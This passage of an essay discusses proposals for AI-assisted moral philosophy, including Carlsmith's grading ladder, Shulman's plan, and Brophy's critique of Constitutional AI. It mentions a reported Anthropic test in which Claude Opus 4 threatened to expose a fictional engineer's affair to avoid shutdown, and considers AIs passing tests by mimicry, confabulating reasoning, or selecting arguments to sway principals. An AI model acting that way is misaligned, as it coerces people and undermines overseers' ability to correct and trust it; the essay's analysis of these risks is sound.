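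In one of Carlsmith's proposals, philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether the philosophers agree with the conclusions, and developers use the grades to improve the AIs. The improved AIs then grade the next generation, and so on. This depends on people being able to recognize better philosophy than they can produce, which is plausible for a step or two. But if each round had an independent 5 percent chance of introducing a lasting mistake, the chance of completing ten rounds without one would be about 60 percent.

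Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed Adelstein for Forethought, doubted that such repeated self-evaluation would work as well as it needs to. The two also discussed the risk that people would select against moral conclusions that seemed weird to them and lock in something mediocre. Graders who rejected conclusions for seeming weird would be applying the narrow test without meaning to.

The other main proposal comes from Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason by different rules, which might give more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would see which AI did best in areas with checkable answers, such as mathematics and forecasting, and then trust it on questions whose answers can't be checked. Unlike the ladder, this plan doesn't use philosophers' approval to choose the AI.

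However, two sets of rules could perform equally well on everything checkable and still differ on ethics. If they differed only in whether a firm judgment about a case can overturn a moral principle, they would make the same weather forecasts, but only one would protect the patient. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning in one area may not carry over to another, but argues that no better plan is available. A reader of the Forethought post still found the worry persuasive. The lack of a better plan is a reason to try this one, but gives little indication of how far to trust the result.

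He would also look for answers that different methods lead to. If the ladder and Shulman's plan led to the same answer, that would be some evidence that it is true, unless the AIs agreed because they had all learned from the same human writing.

### Whether to build in reflective equilibrium

The weight a method gives to judgments about cases affects which moral views it supports. McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, points out that favoring plausible general principles over judgments about cases would make it much easier to defend standard forms of consequentialism, the view that results determine what is right. Developers who trained an AI to favor either principles or judgments about cases would therefore influence whether it recommended equal welfare.

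Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, raised a related objection in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He suspects it could be a mistake to build reflective equilibrium into the definition of human-like philosophy, though he notes that Carlsmith says only that philosophers typically work this way.

DiGiovanni explains why in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He imagines a friend who plays an unfamiliar casino game because playing seems intuitively right, then infers that the odds must be good. He thinks philosophers also reason backwards from verdict to reasons when they let an intuition about what to do in a case count directly in favor of a principle. Judging that one should do something means claiming that decisive reasons support it, so any justification has to come from those reasons. The judgment can help someone find them, but it adds no weight of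 its own.

In the hospital case, then, the principals could not cite their conviction that the hospital may not sacrifice the patient. They would have to look for a reason behind it, perhaps that each patient has a claim that no total of benefits can outweigh, and consider whether they find that reason compelling in itself. If they found no such reason, the conviction would not count against the draft.

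The random killer is a good example of what he objects to, since she built her principle from verdicts about crowds without giving reasons for them. But requiring reasons might not stop her, because she might find her principle compelling in itself.

His advice is riskier when the reasons come from an AI. The principals' judgments about cases may be the only part of their thinking they formed before the draft, and the AI can produce arguments faster than they can answer them. People who gave up every conviction they couldn't defend would tend to adopt the views of whoever argued best.

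DiGiovanni considers the reply that a verdict may reflect good reasons that people cannot yet put into words. He thinks whoever claims this has the burden of proof, because people seldom get feedback on such hunches. That seems reasonable for a philosopher thinking alone, but it would be more prudent to keep a firm verdict as a warning sign and postpone the decision when an AI may have selected the arguments.

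He says he would change his mind if well-designed studies showed that people's hunches about missing reasons were reliable. Principals could test their own hunches by noting each time they felt an argument was wrong but couldn't say why, and later counting how often they found a flaw. Ideally, a colleague would plant flaws in some of the arguments, because people who look hard enough for a flaw may persuade themselves they have found one.

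### Keeping an AI's principles open to revision

Contrary to DiGiovanni, Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that developers should use the wide method explicitly. He thinks they already follow something like it. In his comparison, a model's raw training text resembles unexamined moral intuitions, people's ratings of its answers resemble considered judgments, and the dispositions it learns serve as principles. Testers who try to provoke bad behavior are looking for counterexamples.

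Brophy's main criticism is of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to critique and revise its answers according to a written list of principles. He says the principles may stay fixed while the model's behavior changes to fit them. In wide reflective equilibrium, a troubling case could also lead people to change the principles. He thinks a process that could revise the principles as well as the model's behavior would be more legitimate, especially if it drew on many groups of people and more than one constitution.

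Like Carlsmith, he wants people to judge the process as well as the output. In one test, judges compare an AI's moral answers with a person's. He says this test has "process blindness" because an AI could pass it by mimicry. He also cites an Anthropic test in which Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down. Its good answers to ordinary questions had not predicted this.

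The comparison with reflective equilibrium is inexact in places. Brophy lists the constitution both among the principles and among the background theories, which are supposed to have independent support. He concedes that the constitution is only a set of instructions for the model, and that the designers do the reflecting rather than the model. He also warns that a model may invent explanations of its reasoning after the fact, which limits what principals can learn by asking an AI why it presented something the way it did.

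Revisability also has drawbacks. In the hospital case, the AI would gain nothing by arguing against a fixed principle that protects patients. If the principals could revise it whenever a case seemed to count against it, the AI could look for cases that would persuade them to drop it. They could reduce this risk by allowing revisions only at set times, after a delay, and based on cases that people outside the process had chosen. But if the protection really was a prejudice, each delay would prolong the mistake.
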